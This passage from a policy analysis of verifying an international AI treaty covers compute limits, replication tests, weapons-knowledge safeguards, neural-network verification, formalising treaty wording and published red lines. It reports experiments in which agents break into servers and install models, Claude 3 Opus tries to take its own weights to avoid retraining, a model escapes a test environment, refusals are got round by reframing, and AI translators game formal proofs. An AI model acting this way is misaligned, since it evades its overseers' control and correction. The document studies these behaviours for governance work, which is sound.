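The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made a more controlled comparison of one ability, political persuasion. The results appear in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes as the institute's first public overview of two years of testing. The institute had people discuss political issues with various models, measured how far their views moved compared with a control group, and plotted the change against each model's pre-training compute. It gave the open models identical further training, so that they differed mainly in scale, and the larger ones were more persuasive. But further training aimed at persuasion had more effect than extra scale, and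 smaller open models that received it could rival larger ones. Compute predicts persuasiveness well while other methods stay the same, but a compute limit would not stop developers from changing those methods.

For closed models, the institute relied on compute estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, because the true figures are unknown.

OpenAI's own models departed from the pattern in 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT generations were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training to continue the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI focused on scaling post-training. A compute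 limit set between the two would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5. Before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, Epoch expected it to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

The comparison might reverse if more jobs counted. Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes media reports suggesting that experiments used more of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 than training runs and serving users combined. A treaty could add experiments to A(m), the set of jobs that went into a model. But one experiment may inform several models, so inspectors would have to decide how to divide its operations among them.

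Developers also add ability after training, which the formula for C(m) leaves out. They build scaffolds, programs that give a model tools or split its task into steps. On a software-engineering benchmark, the UK AI Security Institute found that the gain from scaffolds peaked in late 2024, when the best ones raised average success by almost 40 per cent. The gain has since shrunk, for reasons the institute can't determine. Newer "reasoning" models work through a problem step by step before answering, which moves part of the computing from training to use.

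The number of operations needed for a given ability also falls over time. The MIRI drafters' figure, a threefold fall each year, has some indirect support. The institute cites outside data that put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and Epoch AI expects any new frontier ability to be widely available in less than a year. Neither figure shows how much the compute requirement fell, because open developers may have caught up partly by using more compute.

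### Replication

RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's set of replication tests, covers four stages: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing the model on another machine, and keeping it running there. Its 20 families of tasks run in sealed environments, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. The institute reports that on 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at the early stages and struggled with installing a model and keeping it running. In December 2025 the institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

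The results are more informative when a model fails. If a model can't do all the component tasks, it probably can't replicate, but the UK AI Security Institute doesn't claim that a model that passes them all could carry out the whole sequence. A model with a 60 per cent chance at each of the four stages, one attempt at each and independent failures would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. With repeated attempts the figure would be much higher.

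Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence together. They told an AI agent to break into a server they had built with one deliberate weakness, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Successes | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
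|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but got a working copy running in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took control 35 times and got a copy running 29 times. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from moving a large model and getting it to run, the steps at which the institute had found models weakest.

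The cap on outgoing data described earlier would slow this kind of replication. The larger Qwen model fills about 119 gigabytes, and Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. With a cap of 4 gigabytes a day, the transfer alone would take about a month, compared with the 250 days calculated for a one-terabyte model. A treaty would therefore have to set a lower cap for smaller models to delay their transfer as long.

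Air and colleagues acknowledge that their test was easier than a real attack. The servers had no firewalls or intrusion detection, they stored login details where real applications rarely keep them, and the agent knew which machine to attack. Real targets would also need powerful graphics chips, which few machines on the internet have. The comparison between open and closed models is rough, because the closed models did everything in one session while the open ones handed the copying to a second agent. On the other hand, nobody tuned the prompts or the models for the task, and newer models have come out since. In a separate trial, after a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a chain across three further machines in under three hours.

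The refusals matter if a treaty is about behaviour. GPT-5.4's success rate is 33 or 15 per cent, depending on whether refusals are counted. They are weak evidence about ability, since Air and colleagues could often get round a refusal by presenting the task differently.

#### Who has crossed the line

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed in December 2024 that AI systems had already crossed the self-replication line. In a 2025 paper by the same group, according to Air and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model replicated in 70 per cent of attempts. Air and colleagues note that this agent already had access to the target machine, whereas their definition of self-replication requires it to break in first. But their definition also requires a model to copy its own weights. In their experiment, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could not do this because their weights stay on their developers'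 servers, so both installed a Qwen model instead. The highest success rate in the experiment therefore does not count as self-replication under Air and colleagues' definition.

| What counts as replication | Measured result | Has any model done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying itself to a machine it can already use | 70%, in the Fudan group's test | Yes |
| Passing simplified tests of the separate skills | Over 60% on 11 of 20 task families, by the UK AI Security Institute's count | Mostly |
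| Breaking into a prepared server and installing any model | 81%, for Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| Breaking into a prepared server and installing itself | 33%, for Qwen3.6-27B | Yes, open models only |
| Doing this on the open internet against real defences | No measurement in these tests | Not shown |

The replication rule in the previous section doesn't cover published weights, so Opus 4.6 would not break it by installing a Qwen model on an outside server. Monitoring under a compute limit might not catch this either, because the Qwen models ran on one or two chips and the MIRI draft covers only clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Negotiators who wanted to ban this behaviour would need a separate rule against starting any AI model on a machine without its owner's permission. Computer-crime law already forbids people from doing this, so governments might find such a rule easy to accept.

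Models can also reproduce without copying weights. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built a model of about 1.2 million parameters that writes out a program. Running the program trains a new model that writes out the same program. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring received an exact copy of the program. Five commercial flagship models wrote working programs of this kind when asked. Hintze also tested whether a real language model, one of the smallest available, could train a new model on its own output. The new model learned the program almost exactly but only part of the original model's knowledge, and the process took billions of tokens and days of chip time.

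Hintze considers teaching infeasible for large models at present. If it became practical, inspectors would need the training logs to link a child model to its parent, because comparing their weights wouldn't reveal the connection. He also applies the Darwinian definition of life, which requires that copies be able to evolve. A perfect copy of a weight file replicates but doesn't count as living under this definition, because it has no variation for selection to act on. The test is reasonable in biology, but a treaty would have to treat perfect copies as the main case.

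#### Whether models try

In all of these experiments, researchers told the model to replicate. Evidence on whether models try without instructions is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models attempted replication under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. In another study they cite, Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. Air and colleagues note that no weights were transferred when Claude Mythos Preview escaped a test environment in 2026. A ban on attempted replication would need agreed test conditions because the rate of attempts varies so much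 between them.

The leading American companies have stopped using replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy at first listed it as one, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases. Governments that wanted a red line on replication could not copy the companies' current thresholds.

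### Weapons knowledge

Tests of weapons knowledge usually cover dual-use science, which legitimate researchers also need. The UK AI Security Institute asked models and experts with doctorates open-ended questions about biology and chemistry. In biology, the experts scored about 38 per cent, and by 2025 the best models scored up to about 61 per cent.

Whether models help people without training is more relevant to weapons. The institute had non-experts write laboratory procedures for work with viruses, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times higher with AI, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The change in probability depends on how many succeeded without AI. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times higher would mean 54 per cent with AI, and if 2 per cent had succeeded, about 9 per cent. The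 institute scored procedures on a 10-point scale and checked only some of them in a laboratory. Writing a plausible procedure is also easier than carrying it out, so the result shows that AI helps with one step but not how much it helps anyone make a weapon.

Companies train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters, and some of these safeguards have become much stronger. The institute found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get round the safeguards for certain requests in one model as in another released six months earlier. But it found weaknesses in every system it tested. It also found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, with capability explaining about 10 per cent of the variation. Every current system would therefore probably break a treaty rule that "the system never gives an answer in K", the set of forbidden texts. States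 could instead agree on a minimum effort that an attack must take, but they could establish that only by testing, and the results would depend on the skill of the attackers who take part.

Filters can also give different results for the same request depending on how it arrives. Claude Opus 5.5, working as Hintze's coding assistant, wrote the self-replicating programs for his main experiments. But when he requested such a program directly through the provider's interface, its content filter blocked the request.

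Safeguards on published models are weaker still, because anyone who has the weights can remove them with a little further training. Developers can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) claims that filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into models with published weights. The study's materials include prompts that have a model rewrite a dense scientific document as a lecture or a multiple-choice exam while keeping the technical terms and data. Exact-match fingerprints would miss such rewrites, so a treaty would need the classifier described earlier.

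"Tamper-resistant" also means something different for a terrorist than for a state. A terrorist who obtains a filtered model has to find the missing documents and pay for enough training to teach the model what they contain. The more this costs, the better the safeguard, up to the cost of training a new model. A government that trained the model may have kept the documents it removed, in which case it can train the model on them whenever it likes. Data filtering therefore suits an agreement to keep weapons knowledge from third parties, but governments would need other controls to stop each other's weapons programmes.

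### What researchers have proved about neural networks

Each of these tests measures how often something happened in a sample. Proving a property of a neural network itself is a separate research field, and its annual competition gives a good idea of its progress. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a verification tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it.

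The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, about 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This is an impressive score, but the participants vote on which problems to include, so it isn't the success rate for neural networks in general. The problems themselves give a better idea:

| Task of the network | Parameters | Property | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
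| Advising aircraft to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Correct advice across stated ranges of flight conditions | All 186 settled, 139 proved |
| Keeping simple machines within safe states | 1,000 to 4,000 | The controls keep the machine safe from every starting state in a bounded region | All 12 settled, 6 proved |
| Sorting small pictures into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Slight changes to one picture don't change its category | 160 of 200 settled, 127 proved |

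The properties get weaker as the networks get larger. For the tiny controllers, the proof covers every state in the region, though each state consists of only two to six numbers. For the picture classifiers, it covers one picture and its close variations, leaving out the vast majority of pictures. A proof that a language model never reveals weapons knowledge would have to cover every possible conversation.

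The competition includes only very small versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Two image transformers have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The team that proposed them made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. The larger Qwen model in the replication tests, with 122 billion parameters, is about 1.6 million times their size. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes 25 sets of problems in the 2025 round. The 2026 round has 30, but its largest network is still an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which has been among the problems since 2022.

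One set of problems does concern language. Its networks sort sentences into two classes, for example to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. They have about 4,000 parameters and take as input 30 numbers that represent the sentence. A much larger model produces those numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that model. Ladner and colleagues repeat the proposers' suggestion that such small verified networks could screen the inputs to larger systems. The classifier proposed in the previous section for filtering training data could work the same way, but it would still depend on an unverified model to turn each document into numbers.

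A rival government's more immediate objection would be that it has to trust the tool. Several tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample, one of them 955 times because of a bug that its developer has since fixed. Even the winner did so once. The organisers want to require a checkable proof for each property that a tool reports as true, but they call this a "longer term goal". Researchers are working on such proofs. Until they are standard, a result is only as reliable as the tool that produced it, which removes most of the advantage that a proof certificate would have between rivals. AI may make this easier to fix. An AI coding assistant did most of the work on the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months, and the tool had no recorded errors. A government could plausibly build its own verifier quickly and run it on a rival's network, if the rival agreed to hand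 it over.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round their results, and the order of operations can affect the last digits. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample very close to the limit can be valid on one machine and invalid on another. The 2026 organisers therefore checked every counterexample with a fixed version of one program. Two states whose AI runs on different chips would need to agree on a reference program too, or each could reject the other's evidence of a breach.

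These limits apply to proofs about the network itself, not to proofs about an operation counter, a cap on outgoing data or a credential check. With current methods, rival states could realistically exchange certificates only for those last three parts of an AI system. They would have to rely on tests to assess what a model knows and what it tries to do.

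## Experiments in turning agreed words into formal rules

Before engineers can prove anything about a treaty rule, somebody has to translate the sentence that governments signed into a formula. Governments already do something similar with their own laws, a practice called "rules as code". According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand began the practice in 2018, Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since that year, and the French tax administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language for statutes. Two rival states would probably each want to do the translation themselves, so it matters how often separate translators arrive at the same rule.

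### Separate coders, one law

Witt and co-authors had legally trained people encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act in a logical language. According to the summary in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), the coders produced diverging versions unless they first agreed on key terms.

In the first week, three coders each worked alone for up to seven and a half hours on four exceptions to copyright, such as the one for research or study. They had to define every basic term before using it in a rule. On average, two coders shared 4 per cent of their terms and none of their rules. All three then spent two hours agreeing on a list of terms, and in the second week they separately encoded other sections of the Act. They shared 58 per cent of their terms but only 1 per cent of their rules.

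Some of the differences were trivial. When the researchers tidied up names and grammar, the overlap in rules rose to 17 per cent for the first week and 39 per cent for the second. The score also compares the rules' wording, not their effects, so "if A or B, then C" counts as different from the pair "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". Other differences could change the outcome of a case. For example, one coder treated "research or study" as a single condition and another split it in two, and an Australian court has considered research and study separately. The experiment was small and the two weeks covered different sections, so the figures are rough, but even with a shared vocabulary and tidied text, the coders had fewer than half their rules in common.

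In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams a few hours to turn an excerpt of US bankruptcy law into a program that advises debtors, then checked whether the programs gave correct answers. The excerpt covers debts from fraud, family support and student loans. One person can have all three, so the program has to check each separately. Only two teams got this right. Several programs stopped asking questions once a user reported one kind of debt, and some teams thought that enrolling in school would wipe out debts from fraud.

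Adding a law student made little difference. Five of the six teams that paired a computer scientist with a law student got the structure wrong, compared with eight of the nine teams without one. The law students usually understood the statute, but the outlines and flow charts they drew for their partners left gaps, and the programmers then treated the chart as the authority. A treaty's technical annex would play the same role between diplomats and engineers.

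The excerpt also lets courts cancel student loans that cause "undue hardship". All six mixed teams noticed that this term was ambiguous, and five replaced it with something stricter that a computer could apply. Several law students, for example, swapped the courts' "minimal standard of living" for the federal poverty line, although many courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. The teams had little time and consisted of students, so professionals might do better. The participants also didn't notice their errors, which is more worrying for a treaty. Afterwards, 15 of the 19 computer scientists, but none of the six law students, would have let court clerks record their program's output as the official decision. Engineers who coded a treaty would be tempted to tighten vague terms in the same way, and any measurable substitute would probably suit one state better than the other.

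A rule that contains a number can still be coded in different ways. In an experiment that Robohub (2013) attributes to Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti, 52 programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits. The blog Practical Ethics says they used recorded speeds from a car. Escher and colleagues cite speed limits as a law that looks precise but still leads to diverging code. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applies Italy's electoral law to the results of the 2022 general election and finds that people who implement the same text independently can get different outcomes. A compute limit also involves comparing a measurement with a number, and the disputes over which jobs count toward the total are of the same kind.

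### AI systems as translators

Using AI systems to do the translating, which computer scientists call autoformalisation, could be faster and allows larger experiments. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, asked nine AI models to turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions. They then used a solver, a program that searches through combinations of true and false, to find the combinations of facts on which two trees give different verdicts. Of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common to compare, about half gave different verdicts on at least one combination of facts. Pairs that shared most of their structure did so at least as often as the rest.

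One disagreement concerned the EU AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's race from biometric data. The story built from the solver's result was about a company that sells such a system to the police. Four models' trees made the system illegal and four made it legal, because the exception for law enforcement can be read broadly or narrowly, and legal commentators are divided over the same wording. The split did not follow nationality. The trees that prohibited the system came from one American, two Chinese and one French model, and those that allowed it came from two American and two Chinese models. The ambiguity was in the text, and either government's engineers could have read it either way. Vernie and Grabmair gave the models only the article itself, without guidelines or case law, so lawyers with the full context would probably disagree less.

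The method shows where translations differ, but not which one is right. Other researchers have checked correctness by comparing translations with reference versions. On one test set in *FOL-Proof* (2026), language models produced 3,000 translations from English into logic. Of these, 1,712 type-checked, meaning that the software accepted them as well formed, but only 692 were correct. About 60 per cent of the formulas the software accepted therefore had the wrong meaning.

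Asking another AI model to judge the translations hardly helped. A judge based on a Mistral model accepted 97.8 per cent of the correct translations but rejected only 4.8 per cent of the wrong ones. The two rates average about 51 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin.

A round trip is a more demanding check. The AI translates the rule into a formula, describes the formula in English, and translates that description into a second formula. Software then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), rules that failed this test had drifted from their original meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed. But a clear mistake can still pass. If the AI turns "human approval" into "approval from any registered account", the English description will mention registered accounts and the second formula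 will match the first. Strict versions of the check instead reject correct translations, and those tested in *FOL-Proof* rejected almost everything.

Some wrong translations are dangerous because they make a proof easier. In an example from *FaithformBench* (2026), the AI translator Kimina received an invalid claim about a number x for which 3ˣ = 5 and silently changed x to a whole number. No whole number satisfies the equation, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the invalid claim became provable. A treaty rule that covers only "systems registered as autonomous" could become empty in the same way. If nobody registers one, every state can supply a valid certificate. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists a cruder failure, in which the AI adds the conclusion to the assumptions. A state could do this deliberately, so the other side would have to read the assumptions as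 well as run the checker.

Testing formulas on many generated inputs catches other errors. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) ranks candidate formulas for program requirements by using such tests and by comparing the original English with an AI's description of each formula. It points out that the right choice can depend on the purpose. Someone documenting a program wants the formula that the program satisfies, while someone looking for bugs may want the one that it fails. An inspected state and its inspectors would differ in the same way.

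*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) scores how closely statements match by comparing what they imply and what implies them. Using this score to guide an AI translator cut the rate of translations that drifted from their source by 47 per cent, so more than half remained. Faithfulness is hard to check because a computer can run a program to see what it does but can't run an English sentence. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, add that even mathematical statements take their meaning from surrounding text and unstated conventions, which are hard to recover. Mathematicians share most of their conventions, but rival governments may not. Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of AI reasoning about legal contracts, the two human annotators agreed 81 per cent of the time.

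### One sentence, two formulas

Suppose two states sign the sentence "no AI system shall copy itself without human approval". Let a copy event be the moment when a new running copy of an AI system starts. Here are two formal versions:

- **Per-copy version:** for every copy event e, there is an approval that names e, and a human signed it before e.
- **Standing version:** for every copy event e, there is an approval whose limits cover e, and a human signed it before e.

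Both readings are faithful to the English, since people use "approval" when a patient agrees to one particular operation and also when a manager agrees to a budget and lets the staff make the purchases.

Suppose a chatbot runs on a cloud service with automatic scaling, which starts extra copies when traffic rises and shuts them down when it falls. On Monday an engineer signs a setting that allows up to 20 copies. Four are running, each with its own signed approval. That night, while the engineer is asleep, traffic jumps and the scaling software starts 16 more. The operator has broken the per-copy version of the rule 16 times but has not broken the standing version. The two states could agree on every entry in the log and still disagree about whether the operator had cheated.

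The solver that Vernie and Grabmair used would find this case at once. Each copy event raises two yes-or-no questions, and an approval for one named copy counts as a standing approval with a limit of one:

| Did a human approve this copy by name? | Does a wider signed approval cover it? | Per-copy version | Standing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Complies | Complies |
| Yes | No | Complies | Complies |
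| No | Yes | **Breach** | **Complies** |
| No | No | Breach | Breach |

Neither version is satisfactory. The per-copy version would either make ordinary cloud services unworkable or leave tired staff approving requests all night without reading them. The standing version would let a single signature cover a million copies over ten years. Once the negotiators see the third row of the table, though, they can bargain over it. For example, they could accept standing approvals that cover at most 20 copies and expire after 24 hours, then negotiate those two limits.

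"Itself" is also ambiguous, because the scaling software, not the chatbot, starts the new copies. Another faithful formula would count only the copies that the AI system causes, which would exclude the engineer's case. But an AI agent could split its task into 500 parts and send them all to its own service, driving up traffic until new copies start. Inspectors would then have to judge whether the agent caused those copies, and they couldn't tell from the log alone.

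Comparing the formulas would not reveal a gap that they share. They all count running copies, so a system could save its weights to an outside disk without breaching any of them, as long as nobody started a copy there. Vernie and Grabmair found the same limit in their own results when two models made the same mistake about consumer contracts, which comparing them could not reveal.

### Keeping the vagueness or losing it

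Some would say that diplomats should avoid this exercise. If the United States and China had to choose between the two formulas before signing, talks on AI safety might collapse over cloud software, while the words "human approval" would let both sign. Vague words also leave room for unforeseen cases. Escher and colleagues stress that ambiguity in law allows discretion, whereas a formula decides every case in advance, including those in which its drafters would have wanted an exception. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes researchers moving away from literal translation of law into code for related reasons.

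Formalising early is useful because the disagreement exists whether or not anyone writes it down. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* recalls that when computer scientists turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program in the 1980s, the translation exposed hidden imprecision. It is better to discover the disagreement in the third row of the table during negotiations than later, from a rival's data centre, when each side may suspect the other of bad faith, as has happened with disputed terms in arms control.

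There is good evidence on what governments do with vague wording after they accept it. In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, Linos and Pegram (2016) studied the Paris Principles of 1991, which recommend how countries should set up national human rights bodies. They recorded whether the bodies in 107 countries had each of 22 safeguards. The Principles recommend some of these safeguards firmly ("shall"), recommend others flexibly ("may", or in vague terms), and omit the rest. Comparing safeguards by their wording normally proves little, because negotiators save firm language for promises that are easy to keep. That is less likely here, because a working group of four people drafted the text within three days and the meeting adopted it without debate. Experts also later rated the firmly worded safeguards no easier to implement than the others.

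Bodies set up after 1991 had a given safeguard with a probability of 0.74 if the Principles firmly recommended it and 0.55 if they omitted it. Flexibly recommended safeguards were no more common than omitted ones. The gap between firmly recommended and omitted safeguards was wider in authoritarian states (0.81 against 0.42) than in democracies (0.73 against 0.60). In authoritarian states, the probability of having a flexibly recommended safeguard fell from 0.64 in bodies that predate the Principles to 0.44 in later ones, though this comparison is less certain because it involves different countries. Linos and Pegram suggest that when governments find an agreement burdensome, they concentrate on the parts that others can easily check.

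The findings concern written rules for human rights bodies rather than their practice, and military rivals may behave differently. They also can't show how many states firm wording would deter from signing. The Paris text is useful for research because states hardly negotiated it. Observers suspect that many delegations at the United Nations did not know what they were endorsing, whereas two governments bargaining over AI would.

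States can live for years with a vague promise if nobody has to apply it mechanically, and vagueness may help diplomats sign a statement of purpose. But a proof needs a formula, so engineers will have to settle whatever the negotiators leave open. If the treaty doesn't define "human approval", each state's engineers will choose a definition, and the two sides will exchange valid certificates for different claims.

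An agreement could still combine a few formal rules with vaguer promises about everything else, but the Paris results suggest a risk in doing so. Linos has warned that a climate agreement with firm duties to cut emissions and loosely worded duties to adapt might lead states to neglect adaptation. The AI equivalent would be a firm compute limit beside a vague promise of restraint in research on more efficient training. Governments would have reason to respect the limit, which others can check, and to put their effort into the research that undermines it.

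## What published American, Chinese and other positions have in common

Engineers would have less to settle if rival governments had already published firm wording for the same rules. Scientists from China and the West have signed several joint lists of red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that AI systems must never show, and governments have published their own frameworks and orders. These documents overlap most on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. None of the joint lists includes a limit on computing power, although compliance with that rule would be the easiest to prove among the candidates.

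### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of senior researchers that Bengio, Russell, and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang began in 2023. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts, including Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) at the second meeting, held in Beijing that March. The statement covers five dangers: AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, or mislead regulators about any of this.

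Later meetings changed the emphasis. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists asked developers to show that their systems would not cross the Beijing lines (IDAIS, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2024). In Shanghai in July 2025, they concentrated on deception and asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", according to the organisers' summary in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. In London in April 2026, they put cyberattacks and biological misuse by terrorists and criminals first, and mentioned loss of control as a future risk. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the London statement in Chinese and English.

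CeSIA and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a separate campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The two organisations, one French and one international, have collected more than 300 prominent signatories. They give examples of red lines but endorse none in particular.

| Text | Compute | Replication | Weapons knowledge | Cyberattack | Deception | Human control |
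|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | Registration above a threshold | Red line | Red line | Red line | Red line | Red line on seeking power |
| Venice, September 2024 | Declaration of large training runs | Refers to Beijing | Refers to Beijing | Refers to Beijing | Refers to Beijing | Loss of control as a risk |
| Shanghai, July 2025 (summary) | – | – | – | – | Main subject | Main subject |
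| Global Call, September 2025 | – | Example | Example | Example | Example: AI posing as a human | Example: systems must be stoppable |
| London, April 2026 | – | – | Safeguards and limits on access | Thresholds for testing and delay | – | Warning about the future |

The entries in a column often describe different rules. On replication, the Beijing signatories wrote that no AI system should be "able to copy or improve itself" unless a human explicitly gives both "approval and assistance". The word "able" makes this a claim about what a system can do, and nobody knows how to prove such a claim. On a plain reading, open models that can break into a prepared server and install themselves there already violate the rule.

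The Beijing rule requires human assistance as well as approval. In the earlier chatbot example, scaling software started 16 copies overnight under an engineer's standing approval. Even if negotiators accepted that approval, no human assisted, so the operator would have broken the rule if the scaling software counts as part of the AI system. The Global Call's sample rule requires only authorisation, and it covers only "significant" self-improvement, while the Beijing rule covers any self-improvement.

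The Beijing rule forbids AI systems to "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, while the Global Call's example forbids systems that "facilitate" their development. The help with virus procedures that the UK AI Security Institute measured probably meets the "facilitate" standard, but people could dispute whether it substantially increases anyone's ability to design a weapon.

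The cyberattack rules differ in what triggers them. The Beijing signatories would ban systems that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing serious losses, so a system that needs a human to direct each step would be allowed. The campaign gives the example of releasing agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. The scientists in London set no threshold themselves, but asked governments and developers to set capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay release.

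The phrase "human control" covers at least two rules that engineers would formalise differently. The Beijing replication rule requires human approval before a system copies itself. The Global Call's "termination principle" requires that people be able to shut a system down at once if they lose control of it, and in 2023 China's UN ambassador similarly asked that humanity be able to "press the stop button". This second rule could be formalised as a requirement that every listed copy halt within 60 seconds whenever an authorised person sends a stop command. That is a safety property, and a log would show a breach. A system could pass every approval check and still ignore the stop command, or obey the command after copying itself without approval.

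The Beijing signatories wanted developers to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the lines, for example by "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". In London two years later, the scientists recommended formal verification only for strengthening critical digital infrastructure, a use closer to what engineers can do now.

None of these signatures commits a state. The Beijing scientists presented their list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the organisers' side. Enthusiasm was easy to express because the list did not require anything specific of them. In February 2026, China and the United States both declined to sign a non-binding intergovernmental declaration on military AI, as Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out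 of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

### The end-of-2026 target

The Global Call's organisers hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026 and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a set of clear, verifiable ones. Neither seems to have happened. In Delhi, 91 countries and organisations endorsed a voluntary, non-binding declaration, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, and the campaign doesn't claim in its own account of its progress that states adopted any red line there. Michael Kratsios, head of the US delegation, told the summit "We totally reject global governance of AI", though his government signed the declaration, Aletihad (2026) reported. The recurring themes in Geneva were the gap between rich and poor countries, capacity, human rights and the protection of children, according to CADE's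 *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

That left the campaign's last step, a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers before the end of the year. The organisers said either would only invite or launch negotiations, though the public call was for an agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the same date.

The organisers still see convergence, reporting that six risk areas "surfaced independently" at each of six workshops in five countries: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. "Independently" is too strong, because the same organisations ran the campaign and helped convene the workshops, and people who accept an invitation to discuss red lines tend to favour them. The lists also varied. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable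 AI Risks* (2026), the report of one of these events, has seven areas, including human rights and AI control of critical infrastructure, and says that the specific lines "do not represent full consensus among participants".

### What governments and laboratories have adopted

National documents are better evidence of what a state would accept, because people have to work under them. The texts below come from China, Europe and the United States. The triggers that the table lists for the two Chinese documents come from *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished from Forbes.

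| Document | What brings an AI system under it | Main dangers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | A special tier for systems near 10²⁶ operations | Weapons knowledge, loss of control | Guidance |
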